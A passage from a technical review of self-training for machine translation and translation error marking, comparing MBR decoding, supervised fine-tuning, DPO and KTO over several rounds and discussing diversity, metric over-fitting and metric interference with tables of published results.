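| DPO, round 3 | 0.849 | 0.572 | 0.933 | 0.538 |
| KTO, round 1 | 0.842 | 0.573 | 0.925 | 0.529 |
| KTO, round 2 | 0.864 | 0.573 | 0.933 | 0.535 |
| KTO, round 3 | 0.850 | 0.571 | 0.939 | 0.575 |

The first round brought most of the improvement in SoftF1 and all of the lasting improvement in sentence-level accuracy. It also matched or beat fine-tuning on human annotations on every measure, though its lead in sentence-level accuracy was not significant.

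Only system-level accuracy rose up to the second round and declined in the third, although Lyu, Song and Qu write that all three main scores did. SoftF1 did not fall in the third round with any training method, and with KTO it rose by another 0.006. Sentence-level accuracy stayed within 0.004 across all rounds of DPO and KTO. With supervised fine-tuning, it was already falling in round two and had lost 80% of its first-round gain by round three.

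Even the pattern in system-level accuracy is uncertain. All three methods gained between 0.011 and 0.022 in round two and lost between 0.005 and 0.014 in round three. But DPO and KTO had lost 0.008 and 0.009 in round one, so part of their second-round gain was a recovery. The significance tests compared each model with the best untrained or human-trained baseline, not with the previous round. Only the second-round KTO model was significantly better than that baseline on system-level accuracy.

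The drop in sentence-level accuracy under supervised fine-tuning was larger and continued for two rounds, so it is harder to dismiss. Lyu, Song and Qu recommend supervised fine-tuning because no method was clearly better and it requires the least compute. That seems right for a single round, but because of this drop, DPO or KTO looks safer for anyone who plans two or more rounds and needs to rank individual translations.

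### Why diversity should matter

Lyu, Song and Qu base their explanation of the third round on a theory by Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*. Each comparison in MBR decoding is a rough estimate of a candidate's quality. Averaging the estimates helps because some of their errors cancel out, as long as the estimates differ.

Let û_i be the human score for candidate i, u_ij the metric's score for it with candidate j as the reference, and ū_i the average of those scores over all j. Then

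$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\big[(\hat{u}_i - \bar{u}_i)^2\big]}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\big[(\hat{u}_i - u_{ij})^2\big]}_{\text{bias}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\big[(\bar{u}_i - u_{ij})^2\big]}_{\text{diversity}}$$

where E stands for the average over the candidates, or over candidates and references. "Bias" here means how far the individual estimates are from the human score, and "diversity" is their variance around their own average. The equation is an identity, so it holds for any metric and any set of candidates.

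Take one candidate with a human score of 0.85 and only two references:

| Scores against the two references | Bias | Diversity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.90 | 0.0125 | 0.0100 | 0.0025 |
| 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.0225 |
| 0.85 and 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, averaging removes most of the error. Both other rows have zero diversity, but one has the largest error in the table and the other has no error.

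Kamigaito and colleagues prove that diversity must go to zero as bias does, because estimates that are all correct are also all equal. But low diversity doesn't imply low bias, since the estimates may all share the same mistake.

They also tested the theory on translation, summarisation and image captioning, varying how they drew the references and how many they used. The error term predicted the order of the results fairly well but not the size of the differences. More diversity was not always better. In English–German translation with 64 references, plain sampling gave more diverse scores than epsilon sampling but also more bias. The translations chosen with plain sampling scored 85.9 on COMET22 (multiplied by 100), compared with 86.2 for epsilon sampling. Beam search, the least diverse method, led to a score of 85.8.

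The theory is an uncertain guide to self-training for two reasons. First, it describes errors in the estimated scores, but an error that raises every candidate's score equally doesn't change which one is chosen. Second, self-training simultaneously changes the diversity of the estimates and the diversity of the candidates being scored. Kamigaito and colleagues point out that the equation covers the former but doesn't explain the latter.

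### Whether falling variance explains the stall

Lyu, Song and Qu used the variance of the estimated utility, presumably the diversity term in the theory, as an indirect measure of the error. Under supervised fine-tuning, the variance fell from 0.0239 in the base model to 0.0142 after round one and 0.00169 after round two (standard deviations of about 0.15, 0.12 and 0.04). They conclude that the error had become hard to reduce further, so a third round could bring little improvement.

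Each round's candidates come from the previous round's model, so that model's variance is the one that matters for the round. The next table lists that variance beside the changes that followed.

| Method and round | Variance of the model supplying candidates | Change in system-level accuracy | Change in sentence-level accuracy | Change in SoftF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 1 | 0.0239 | 0.000 | +0.060 | +0.046 |
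| Supervised, 2 | 0.0142 | +0.011 | −0.014 | +0.019 |
| Supervised, 3 | 0.00169 | −0.005 | −0.034 | 0.000 |
| DPO, 1 | 0.0239 | −0.008 | +0.051 | +0.054 |
| DPO, 2 | 0.000486 | +0.017 | +0.002 | +0.004 |
| DPO, 3 | 0.000296 | −0.011 | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| KTO, 1 | 0.0239 | −0.009 | +0.055 | +0.051 |
| KTO, 2 | 0.00311 | +0.022 | 0.000 | +0.008 |
| KTO, 3 | 0.000157 | −0.014 | −0.002 | +0.006 |

A round can help even when its candidates have low variance. The clearest example is the second DPO round, in which system-level accuracy rose by 0.017 and no score fell, although the candidates had less than a third of the variance of those in the third supervised round.

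Sentence-level accuracy fits the explanation even less well. Both drops of more than 0.002 occurred with supervised fine-tuning, which had the highest variance of the three methods in each of those rounds.

Some of the figures support the explanation. The two lowest variances in the table came before the two largest drops in system-level accuracy, and SoftF1 gains were much smaller once variance had fallen. But variance fell in every round under every method, so anything else that changed steadily from round to round would fit these results about as well. Reusing the same translations three times could be one such factor.

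The low variance after a single DPO round is less surprising because DPO directly makes the worst candidates less probable, which removes the low end of the range. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found a similar difference in two general-purpose language models, whose output lost much more diversity in DPO than in supervised fine-tuning.

Successful training should reduce variance if the candidates that disappear are bad ones. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites evidence that preference-tuned models keep more diversity among their high-quality outputs, which suggests that some of the lost diversity was not worth keeping.

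Candidates can also come to agree while getting worse. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) describes training a chart-reading model on its own majority answers, using 250 examples. On chart types left out of training, accuracy fell in all five runs, by 8.4 to 18.8 points when the model answered from a single image. The paper also reports that the model became more consistent with itself on those types. The task is different and the training set was tiny, but the result shows that we can't judge whether a round worked from agreement alone.

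The bias is not reported, but Kamigaito and colleagues approximate it by comparing each candidate's scores against the other candidates with its score against a human reference, which the WMT24 annotations would make possible here. If bias fell along with variance, the model was converging on good annotations, but if it stayed high, the candidates had converged on shared mistakes.

### Whether the model learned to mark too little

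Another possible explanation is that the model learned to mark fewer errors. SoftF1 depends on the sum of absolute differences, and the annotation that minimises that sum leaves a character unmarked unless about half of the candidates mark it. This is only approximate, since the denominators also matter and MBR decoding has to choose an existing candidate. But if only 40% of the candidates mark a real error, the chosen annotation would tend to omit it, and error reinforcement would lead fewer candidates to mark it in the next round.

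A first round of self-training could help by correcting a tendency to mark too many major errors, and later rounds could then overcorrect. In the 2025 paper, Lyu and colleagues counted the errors marked by Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model. On the test set, its most probable candidates marked 18,900 major errors and the candidates chosen with SoftF1 marked 13,100, while human annotators marked 9,000. Marked minor errors rose slightly, from 18,700 to 20,100, compared with 15,500 for the humans.

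The same paper shows how marking fewer errors affects a system's scores. xCOMET can also mark errors and gives a confidence for each one, so Lyu and colleagues discarded those below a series of thresholds. The table compares results at the two extremes with those of the supervised model from the newer study.

| System | System-level accuracy | Sentence-level accuracy | SoftF1 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
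| xCOMET, all marked errors | 0.757 | 0.553 | 0.889 | 0.302 |
| xCOMET, strictest threshold | 0.657 | 0.518 | 0.928 | 0.560 |
| Supervised model, round 1 | 0.851 | 0.578 | 0.920 | 0.497 |
| Supervised model, round 3 | 0.857 | 0.530 | 0.939 | 0.577 |

In both cases SoftF1 and F1 rose while sentence-level accuracy fell. Deleting marks alone can therefore produce much of the pattern seen under supervised fine-tuning. It would also lower the variance, because halving the length of the marked passages roughly halves the differences between candidates and cuts the variance to about a quarter, even if the candidates disagree just as often about where the errors are.

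Two results count against this explanation. System-level accuracy fell by 0.100 for xCOMET but held steady for the supervised model, which must still have marked enough errors to separate good systems from bad ones. The third KTO round ended with almost the same SoftF1 and F1 as the third supervised round, but its sentence-level accuracy stayed at 0.571. Perhaps learning from the worst candidates, or staying closer to the frozen copy, kept that accuracy from falling. Counting the errors each model marked after each round would be an easy way to find out.

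### How far the results reach

The three-round results come from one base model and one year's test set, so they may depend on the particular model or on the systems that entered WMT24. The benefit of a first round has somewhat broader support. When Lyu and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 with one round of DPO, its system-level accuracy rose from 0.820 to 0.857 and its SoftF1 from 0.922 to 0.938. Both scores were slightly higher than those of the MBR decoding it learned from.

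Lyu and colleagues used SoftF1 both to select the training data and to evaluate the result, which favours any method that optimises it. They acknowledge this in the 2025 paper and note that they had no neutral measure of overlap. The problem is less serious than using COMET for both purposes, since SoftF1 compares the final output with human annotations and has no learned blind spots. The two ranking measures also use human annotations and were not used for selection, so they are better evidence of whether later rounds helped.

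Error marking probably also loses diversity faster than translation does. A sentence usually has many acceptable translations, but error-marking outputs are short, and the right answer for a good translation is often to mark nothing, so many candidates can become identical. We therefore can't infer from the variances measured here how quickly the candidates converged in Czech–Ukrainian or English–German.

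Choosing among the candidates with the human annotation as the reference would directly test whether they have run out of variety. For Llama 3.3 before training, this raised sentence-level accuracy from 0.571 to 0.845 and SoftF1 from 0.932 to 0.981. Lyu and colleagues warn that these figures are optimistic, because each translation had only one annotator and another might have marked it differently. Still, the candidates included much better annotations than those chosen by agreement. If the same test after round two still found much better candidates, the problem would be how the loop chooses among them; otherwise, the loop would need more varied candidates.

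Generating more candidates is unlikely to be enough. With Llama 3.3, increasing the number from 256 to 1,024 raised SoftF1 by 0.002 and left sentence-level accuracy unchanged. Lyu, Song and Qu plan to look for ways to keep the candidates varied during training, but results from Kamigaito and colleagues suggest that this could also bring back worse candidates.

Kamigaito and colleagues instead added diversity through the metric by averaging the scores of eight versions of COMET trained from different random starts. In English–German, this raised the COMET22 score by about 0.2 points with 64 references. SoftF1 is a fixed formula, so it can't be retrained, but a loop could combine it with a different utility metric. Lyu and colleagues suggest one that compares the overall scores of two annotations. Used alone with Llama 3.3, that metric gave better sentence-level accuracy than SoftF1 (0.579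 against 0.571) but a lower SoftF1 score (0.898 against 0.932). Combining the two metrics might preserve the sentence-level accuracy that supervised fine-tuning lost after its first round.

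## Preference training on MBR choices, in translation and instruction following

A model can learn to prefer candidates with high MBR scores over candidates with low ones, instead of copying the candidate that MBR decoding picks. In translation, one round of this training on pairs let a model using beam search roughly match MBR decoding, and the researchers ran no further rounds. Another team ran three rounds on instruction following, where a model answers general requests. The third round still raised scores on one benchmark but added almost nothing on the other.

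### What the rejected candidate adds

Training only on the winner doesn't show the model what to avoid. A preference pair also includes a candidate from the bottom of the ranking, which gives a clearer contrast when the candidates are similar. In the earlier example with three candidates, B's average score of 0.80 was only 0.04 above the mean of all three, but 0.10 above the lowest score, C's.

Training on preference pairs could either slow or speed up error reinforcement. If every candidate gets a name wrong, both outputs in the pair contain the mistake, so comparing them does little to make the mistake more likely, whereas training the model to copy the winner would reinforce it. But if only C gets the name right, as supposed earlier, C becomes the rejected candidate, and training pushes the model directly away from the correct name.

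### How the reference model limits drift

DPO measures the model's changes against a frozen copy, the reference model. For an input x with preferred output y⁺ and rejected output y⁻, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(M), \qquad M = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]$$

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and σ converts the margin M to a number between 0 and 1. The two models are identical at the start, so M is 0. As M grows, that pair's weight in the gradient shrinks in proportion to 1 − σ(M), and when M is about 2.9, the weight is a tenth of its initial value.

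The constant β sets how far the model must move before the training signal fades. The odds of the preferred output over the rejected one have to grow about 67-fold with β at 0.7 and about six trillion-fold with β at 0.1, so the lower value lets the model drift much further.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two outputs' log-probabilities. If the preferred output's log-probability falls by 2 and the rejected one's falls by 8, M grows as much as if the preferred output's had risen by 6 and the rejected one's had not changed. In the first case, the lost probability goes to other outputs, which the metric may never have scored.

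### One round in translation

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, applied preference training on MBR choices to BLOOMZ and BLOOMZ-mt, two multilingual language models with 7.1 billion parameters each. BLOOMZ-mt had extra training in translation. For each source sentence, they sampled 8 to 32 candidates from the model and ranked them by MBR score, with BLEURT as the utility metric.

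They tried several ways of forming pairs:

- the best candidate against the worst
- the best against the middle one, and the middle one against the worst
- neighbours in the ranking, or candidates a fixed number of places apart

The choice of scheme and number of candidates made little difference, with BLEURT scores between 62.3 and 64.2. The main results use the middle candidate, which gives two pairs per sentence.

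The source sentences came from the WMT20 test sets, without their human translations. Yang and colleagues don't give the number of sentences, but WMT test sets usually have at most a few thousand, far fewer than the 8 million in the Czech–Ukrainian experiment.

The table shows averages over four test sets, two from Chinese to English and two from English to Chinese.

| Model and decoding | BLOOMZ, BLEURT | BLOOMZ, BLEU | BLOOMZ-mt, BLEURT | BLOOMZ-mt, BLEU |
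|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, beam search | 58.7 | 18.6 | 59.9 | 20.0 |
| Before training, MBR with 8 candidates | 62.3 | 15.7 | 63.0 | 17.3 |
| Before training, MBR with 32 candidates | 64.3 | 16.6 | 65.0 | 18.0 |
| After DPO, beam search | 63.3 | 20.8 | 65.3 | 20.9 |

After training, BLOOMZ with beam search achieved about four fifths of the BLEURT gain from 32-candidate MBR decoding, and BLOOMZ-mt achieved all of it. Both beat 8-candidate MBR decoding, although most of the training used only 8 candidates.

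BLEURT chose the pairs and was also the main measure of success, but the BLEU results are reassuring. MBR decoding lowered BLEU, but training on its rankings raised it above the starting model's score, so the models did more than imitate the MBR choices. One likely reason is that the rejected candidates taught them to avoid basic faults. BLOOMZ-mt probably had many such faults, because ordinary fine-tuning on human translations raised its average BLEU on the same test sets to 26.4.

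Yang and colleagues also varied β on one of the Chinese-to-English test sets, pairing candidates a fixed distance apart.

| β | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.3 | 16.4 |
| 0.1 | 64.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 64.8 | 11.8 |
| 0.5 | 64.0 | 14.3 |
| 0.7 | 63.3 | 16.4 |
| 0.9 | 61.8 | 17.6 |

Training with a low β over-fitted to the metric within a single round. With β at 0.3, BLEURT reached its highest score while BLEU lost more than a quarter of its value. The team noticed that low β values led to repetitive output, which BLEURT evidently didn't penalise enough, so the drop in BLEU probably didn't just reflect different wording. They chose a β of 0.7 for the main results.

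Yang and colleagues did not measure output length, but it seems to have grown. When they applied DPO to the version of BLOOMZ-mt already fine-tuned on human translations, BLEU fell from 44.2 to 27.3 on French to English. It also fell slightly on two other test sets and rose on the remaining three. They attributed the losses to over-generation, where the model writes more than it should.

The evidence that the preferred translations became more probable is also indirect. The team inferred it from the margin M, which grew during training, including on sentences that the model had not trained on. But the margin also grows when both probabilities fall and the rejected translation's falls faster. Reporting the two log-probabilities separately would have shown which happened.

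Yang and colleagues ran only one round. They also didn't train a model on the winners alone, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from using pairs.

### Three rounds of instruction following

Ian Wu, Patrick Fernandes and colleagues made that comparison and repeated the loop in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*. They started from Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 3,000 example conversations. In every round, the latest model wrote 12 answers to each of 3,000 new prompts, and they used DPO to train it on the best and worst answers.

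The utility metric was Prometheus-2-7B, a language model trained to act as a judge. Given the prompt, a scoring guide, a candidate answer and a reference answer, it writes an explanation and gives a score from 1 to 5. Prometheus can also score an answer without a reference, so Wu and colleagues could run the same loop on answers chosen without one, the counterpart of QE reranking.

A different judge, GPT-4o, graded the results. On AlpacaEval 2.0, it compared the model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4's answers, and the score is the model's win rate, corrected for length. On MT-Bench, the model answered the opening questions of 80 conversations, and GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 10.

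| Model | AlpacaEval, 7B | AlpacaEval, 13B | MT-Bench, 7B | MT-Bench, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.18 | 8.24 | 5.43 | 5.85 |
| Starting model with MBR decoding | 9.99 | 13.6 | 5.78 | 6.31 |
| MBR pairs, round 1 | 5.68 | 10.8 | 5.78 | 6.48 |
| MBR pairs, round 2 | 7.22 | 13.9 | 6.11 | 6.73 |
| MBR pairs, round 3 | 8.86 | 15.3 | 6.14 | 6.75 |
| Reference-free pairs, round 1 | 5.78 | 10.3 | 5.78 | 6.08 |
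| Reference-free pairs, round 2 | 6.22 | 11.2 | 5.91 | 6.41 |
| Reference-free pairs, round 3 | 6.40 | 12.8 | 5.88 | 6.56 |

Whether the gains shrank depends on the benchmark. On MT-Bench, the third round of MBR training added only 0.03 and 0.02 points for the two models. On AlpacaEval, the smaller model's gains grew each round (0.50, 1.54 and 1.64 points), while the larger model's gain fell from 3.1 points in round two to 1.4 in round three. AlpacaEval deserves more weight because it has ten times as many prompts, but Wu and colleagues give no significance tests for either benchmark.

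For the 7-billion-parameter model, the two kinds of pairs gave nearly equal results after round one, but by round three the version trained on MBR pairs led by 2.46 points on AlpacaEval.

The team also trained the smaller model on the winners alone. Its AlpacaEval score went from 5.18 to 5.52, 6.75 and then 6.48, and its MT-Bench score hardly changed. Training on pairs with DPO clearly worked better, but the training settings also differed. DPO used nearly 1,900 updates per round at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, while training on the winners alone used about 280 at a rate ten times higher.

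The benefit of pairs probably depends on the task, since they made much less difference in the error-marking experiment.

Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned the base versions of their starting models on 12,000 existing answers from GPT-3.5. The smaller model scored 6.35 on AlpacaEval and 5.55 on MT-Bench, about the same as after three rounds of supervised training on its own MBR-selected outputs and well below its scores after three rounds of preference training on MBR pairs. In Google's translation experiments, training on an external teacher's outputs worked better than training on the model's own, but both used the same supervised method.

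The gains seem to be real and not just the result of a bias the two judges share. Four volunteers compared the 13-billion-parameter model's answers before and after three rounds of training on MBR pairs. Across 60 prompts, they preferred the trained model 28 times and the original 6 times, with 26 ties. For training on reference-free pairs, the count was 20 to 7, with 33 ties. But the volunteers didn't compare one round with the next, so the evidence that the third round helped comes from GPT-4o's grades.

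The utility metric mattered a great deal. When Wu and colleagues replaced Prometheus with ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, both models' scores rose from round one to round two on both benchmarks, then fell in round three. Each round still used new prompts, so reused training data can't explain the decline. Over-fitting to word overlap is a more likely cause, although the team doesn't report the models' ROUGE scores.

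### When the reference model moves

Wu and colleagues started each round from the latest model and apparently used it as the new reference. In that case, β limits the drift in each round but not the total. With β at 0.7, training on the same pair in three rounds could raise the odds of the preferred output about 300,000-fold, instead of 67-fold, before the push faded to the same level.

They used a β of 0.1, the value that led to repetitive translations in Yang and colleagues' test. Three rounds of training with this value did little harm to general ability, as no score on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by more than 1.0 point.

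Other work suggests that the choice of reference model can determine whether a third round helps. In an instruction-following experiment in *TPMM-DPO* (2026), the win rate of ordinary repeated DPO fell from 28.7 in round two to 23.4 in round three. Using a plain average of the earlier models as the reference gave 31.6 in round three, and an average with learned weights gave 38.8. This is good evidence that the decline was avoidable, at least in that setup, and the same change would be easy to try in translation.

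Later rounds can also stop helping when people choose the preference pairs. *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025) describes a speech synthesis experiment in which each round used 200 human-labelled pairs, with the previous round's model as the reference. Listener preference peaked in round two. Over-fitting to an automatic metric can't be the cause, since no metric was used to choose the pairs. The researchers suspect that the preferred and rejected samples became too similar for the model to learn much from them.

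*BideDPO* (2025) offers the same explanation, along with over-fitting to the automatic scorer, for why an image generator improved for three rounds and got worse in the fourth. Neither team appears to have tested its explanation directly.

### What carries over to translation

Per-round results for preference training in translation are hard to find, and recent systems mostly build their preference pairs only once. The DPO baseline in *RL from Teacher-Model Refinement* (2025) used a fixed set of pairs, each with one translation from the model and one from GPT-4o, ranked by reference-free COMET. *CLewR* (2026) uses a different kind of repetition, restarting the curriculum (the order of training examples) during preference training.

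Even one round of preference training doesn't always improve translation. *Tower+* found little or no improvement from DPO over supervised fine-tuning, and chose a variant that gives more weight to pairs the current model is likely to produce. Generating new pairs in each round is another way to keep the training data close to the model's current output.

Shiroma (2025), in *SH at WMT25 General Machine Translation Task*, used SimPO, which needs no reference model, with human translations as the preferred examples and the model's own translations as the rejected ones. In English to Japanese, COMET22 rose from 0.8368 to 0.8453 while BLEU fell from 49.89 to 48.11. The drop in BLEU is much smaller than the one Yang and colleagues saw with a low β, and a change in wording might account for it.

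In instruction following, a third round can still help when every round has new prompts. The Czech–Ukrainian, English–German and error-marking experiments all reused their inputs. But Wu and colleagues' models had also started with very little fine-tuning, so they had more room to improve than a strong translation system would have.

Open-ended answers also vary more than translations, because two good translations must express the same meaning, while two good answers to a request for holiday ideas may have nothing in common. Later rounds therefore probably have more varied candidates to choose from in instruction following, so translation could reach a plateau sooner. But agreement among candidates should be better evidence of quality in translation, because a translation must be faithful to its source text.

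The advantage of MBR pairs over reference-free ones is less likely to carry over to translation. Prometheus gives whole-number scores, so many of the 12 answers must tie when it scores each one once. MBR decoding averages several scores, which breaks most ties. COMET and the QE metrics used in translation give continuous scores and don't have this problem. In a decoding test without any training, Wu and colleagues found that Starling-RM-7B, a reference-free model with continuous scores, did slightly better than MBR decoding with Prometheus. In Google's English–German self-training, QE choices also beat MBR choices.

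Length is the biggest reason for caution. Wu and colleagues' models wrote longer answers after every round of training on MBR pairs, while training on reference-free pairs or to copy the winner lengthened them only a little. Extra detail can make an answer more helpful, but it is an error in a translation if it isn't in the source. If repeated training also lengthened translations, they could get worse each round unless the utility metric penalised additions. BLEURT didn't prevent over-generation in Yang and colleagues' single round.

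## Tests of what happens when one metric both chooses and judges

Choosing translations by a metric can favor faults such as over-generation, because the top-scoring candidate is often one that the metric overrates. When human raters judged translations in six language pairs, those chosen with a single metric were generally no better than ordinary output, even though other metrics scored them higher. Choosing with several different metrics did help. Nearly all of this evidence comes from choosing once, without training on the choices, so applying it to a second or third round of training is partly inference.

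### How choosing by score also selects errors

Suppose a candidate's score is its true quality plus the metric's error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of four candidates then scores about 1.46 higher than the average candidate. Because quality and error vary equally, on average only half of that gain is an improvement in true quality.

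For other standard deviations, σ_q for quality and σ_e for error, the expected values are

$$\text{score gain} = c_n\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}, \qquad \text{real share} = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

where c_n depends only on the number of candidates and is about 1.03 for four and 2.8 for 256. A larger set of candidates therefore increases the real gain and the error in the same proportion.

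| Variance of quality | Variance of error | Gain in score | Real gain | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.15 | 0.23 | 20% |
| 0 | 1 | 1.03 | 0 | 0% |

Quality probably varies less in later rounds, once the model has stopped producing its worst translations, while the metric stays as unreliable as before. If the variance of quality falls from 1 to 0.25, the score gain shrinks by only a fifth, but the real gain shrinks by more than two thirds. The selection gain measured with the utility metric can therefore remain large even when another round would improve the translations little.

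Independent errors in the metric can cancel the benefit of choosing, but they can't make the chosen translation worse than the average candidate. If all the candidates are equally good, choosing among them doesn't change quality. Quality falls only if the metric gives higher scores to features that harm the translation, such as fluent but invented details, and its errors have a strong negative correlation with quality. With a quality variance of 0.25 and an error variance of 1, that correlation must be below −0.5.

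Using random samples as candidates can also cause a loss, because they are usually worse than the model's ordinary output, as they were in Google's English–German experiments. Suppose ordinary output is 0.5 better than the average candidate in the example. A chosen translation with a real gain of 0.23 over that average is then 0.27 worse than ordinary output, but the metric scores it 0.65 better (if it scores ordinary output correctly on average). This should be less of a problem with beam search candidates.

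### Human raters and metrics disagreed

Researchers often try to avoid the problem by judging the results with a different metric. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested this approach in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They used Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro to produce 128 candidate translations per sentence in 14 language pairs, then chose among them with 17 metrics, 12 that use references and five QE metrics. A few of the metrics covered only African or Indian languages.

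Raters then carried out professional-style MQM annotation for six of the language pairs, with 400 source segments per pair. The same rater scored every version of a segment. In the table below, the human scores are averages over those six pairs, and lower is better. The automatic scores are averages over all 14 pairs. No method in the table used xCOMET-XXL to choose outputs, so it serves as a held-out metric.

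| Method | All errors | Accuracy errors | xCOMET-XXL | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.52 | 0.80 | 82.3 | 57.2 |
| MBR with MetricX | 1.59 | 0.98 | 85.5 | 50.3 |
| QE reranking with MetricX-QE | 1.77 | 1.06 | 84.4 | 49.3 |
| MetricX-QE filter, then MBR with MetricX | 1.53 | 0.95 | 85.6 | 50.7 |
| Several metrics, including word overlap | 1.27 | 0.70 | 85.2 | 57.4 |
| Several metrics, without word overlap | 1.28 | 0.70 | 85.8 | 56.1 |

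Every method scored higher than greedy decoding on xCOMET-XXL, a held-out neural metric. However, the raters found no improvement from MetricX and significantly worse translations from MetricX-QE. Evaluating with only the held-out metric would therefore have wrongly suggested that both methods improved translation.

Most of the loss in quality was in accuracy. The outputs chosen with MetricX had fewer errors of style, terminology and local convention than greedy output (0.30 against 0.43), but accuracy errors rose by more than these errors fell.

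In one example, a Chinese customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller answers "not yet", but says it can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and xCOMET-XXL both chose a translation in which the item was out of stock. The rater gave it 10 penalty points for accuracy errors and gave the greedy translation none. COMET22 and a later version of CometKiwi scored the wrong translation lower than the greedy one, so a combination of metrics avoided it.

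Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MetricX made such choices because it compares a translation with the other candidates and doesn't use the source. A translation with fabricated content can then be chosen if many candidates share the fabrication, and training on it could reinforce the error. This can't be the whole explanation, because MetricX-QE does use the source and its choices had even more accuracy errors.

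The combined methods ranked all 128 candidates by each metric separately and chose the one with the best average rank. Their advantage over greedy decoding was highly significant. But combining MetricX-QE with MetricX barely helped, so the benefit seems to depend on using metrics with different faults.

The raters judged translations chosen with COMET22, the kind that Guttmann and colleagues trained on, in only two language pairs. The error scores for these translations were close to those for greedy decoding (2.07 against 2.22 for English–German and 2.65 against 2.56 for Chinese–English).

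These results differ from those of Freitag and colleagues, whose professional translators preferred translations chosen with BLEURT to beam search output. Kovacs and colleagues think that choosing with one metric mainly improved the fluency and style of older models' translations, and that newer models are already fluent. Gemini's greedy output had a lower error score than the human reference translations (1.52 against 1.80). If they are right, a single metric becomes less useful as the model improves, which is a reason to expect less from later rounds of self-training. But they tested only one model, used one rater per segment and did not have translations chosen with BLEURT rated, so the decline in usefulness over time is still a hypothesis.

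### Metric interference and a way to correct for it

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem metric interference, which occurs when the same metric, or a related one, both shapes a system and evaluates it. Interference is direct when the metric chooses the translations under test, as in MBR decoding, and indirect when it only influences the model's weights, for instance by choosing the training data. Self-training is a case of indirect interference, which the team expected to be milder.

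One study tested the direct case, in which the same metric chooses and judges. Tower-v2, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, generated 20 candidates per sentence, and COMET22 chose among them. In English to Chinese, COMET rose from 87.22 to 88.38 while chrF fell from 43.23 to 39.75. The study then compared this change with the more ordinary improvement from moving to the model's 70-billion-parameter version. Among sentences whose chrF did not change, the COMET-chosen translations gained almost 2 COMET points on average, while the larger model's translations showed no particular tendency to gain.

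Choosing outputs with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, though less. The two metrics' scores correlate at 0.75, which is consistent with the concern that related metrics inflate each other's scores. The team found a similar distortion when comparing COMET with human scores. At WMT24, the Tower entry that used COMET for MBR decoding ranked first by automatic metrics in all 11 language pairs, but not by human evaluation.

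Pombal and colleagues tested the indirect kind by fine-tuning a small Gemma model on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or by highest score on a QE metric. The model trained on a metric's selection again scored best on that metric, but most other metrics also improved. With CometKiwi's selection, BLEU rose from 21.70 to 26.16. This setup is closer to self-training than MBR decoding alone is, but the metric was filtering existing translations of uneven quality, and removing bad pairs from such data probably improves scores on any sensible metric.

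Their correction, MINTADJUST, changes the evaluation and leaves the translations alone. It works in three steps:

1. Take translations from one or more systems that did not use metrics to choose their output, and score them with many metrics.
2. Train a regression model to predict the interfering metric's score from the other metrics' scores.
3. For the affected system, replace the interfering metric's actual score with the prediction.

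If COMET has risen much more than expected from the other metrics, the prediction removes the excess. The method needs no human ratings. A test on the WMT24 systems measured how well a metric agrees with human raters about which of two systems is better and how certain the difference is.

| Evaluation method | All pairs with the Tower entry | Pairs with other strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, the interfering metric | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
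| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| Average of several metrics, scaled by system | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

MINTADJUST's lead is tiny. Its best variant used only reference-based metrics, learned from all the other systems, and reached 0.8656, but the team found that variant by comparing results on the same test data. It may be more useful to know that switching from COMET to MetricX or xCOMET made the evaluation slightly worse, even though COMET had chosen the translations.

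Nobody appears to have used MINTADJUST between rounds of self-training. It would be easy to learn the relationship between metrics on the original model's output and apply it after each round. But the corrected score can only reflect problems that at least one of the other metrics detects.

### Wrong numbers and names

In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich translated between English and German, chose from 100 samples per sentence, and checked the numbers in the chosen translations. After they removed false alarms by hand, 4.6% of the numbers were wrong with chrF++ as the utility metric, 7.2% with COMET's 2020 version, and 16.6% with a 2021 version trained on MQM ratings. In one case, COMET chose a translation in which a musician left a band in 1980, but the year in the source was 1970.

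They also changed one detail at a time in a correct translation and measured how far its average COMET score fell. Changing a common noun lowered the score by 0.232, a name by 0.068 and a number by only 0.037. These gaps remained when they compared the translations with human references instead of samples, so poor samples were not the only cause.

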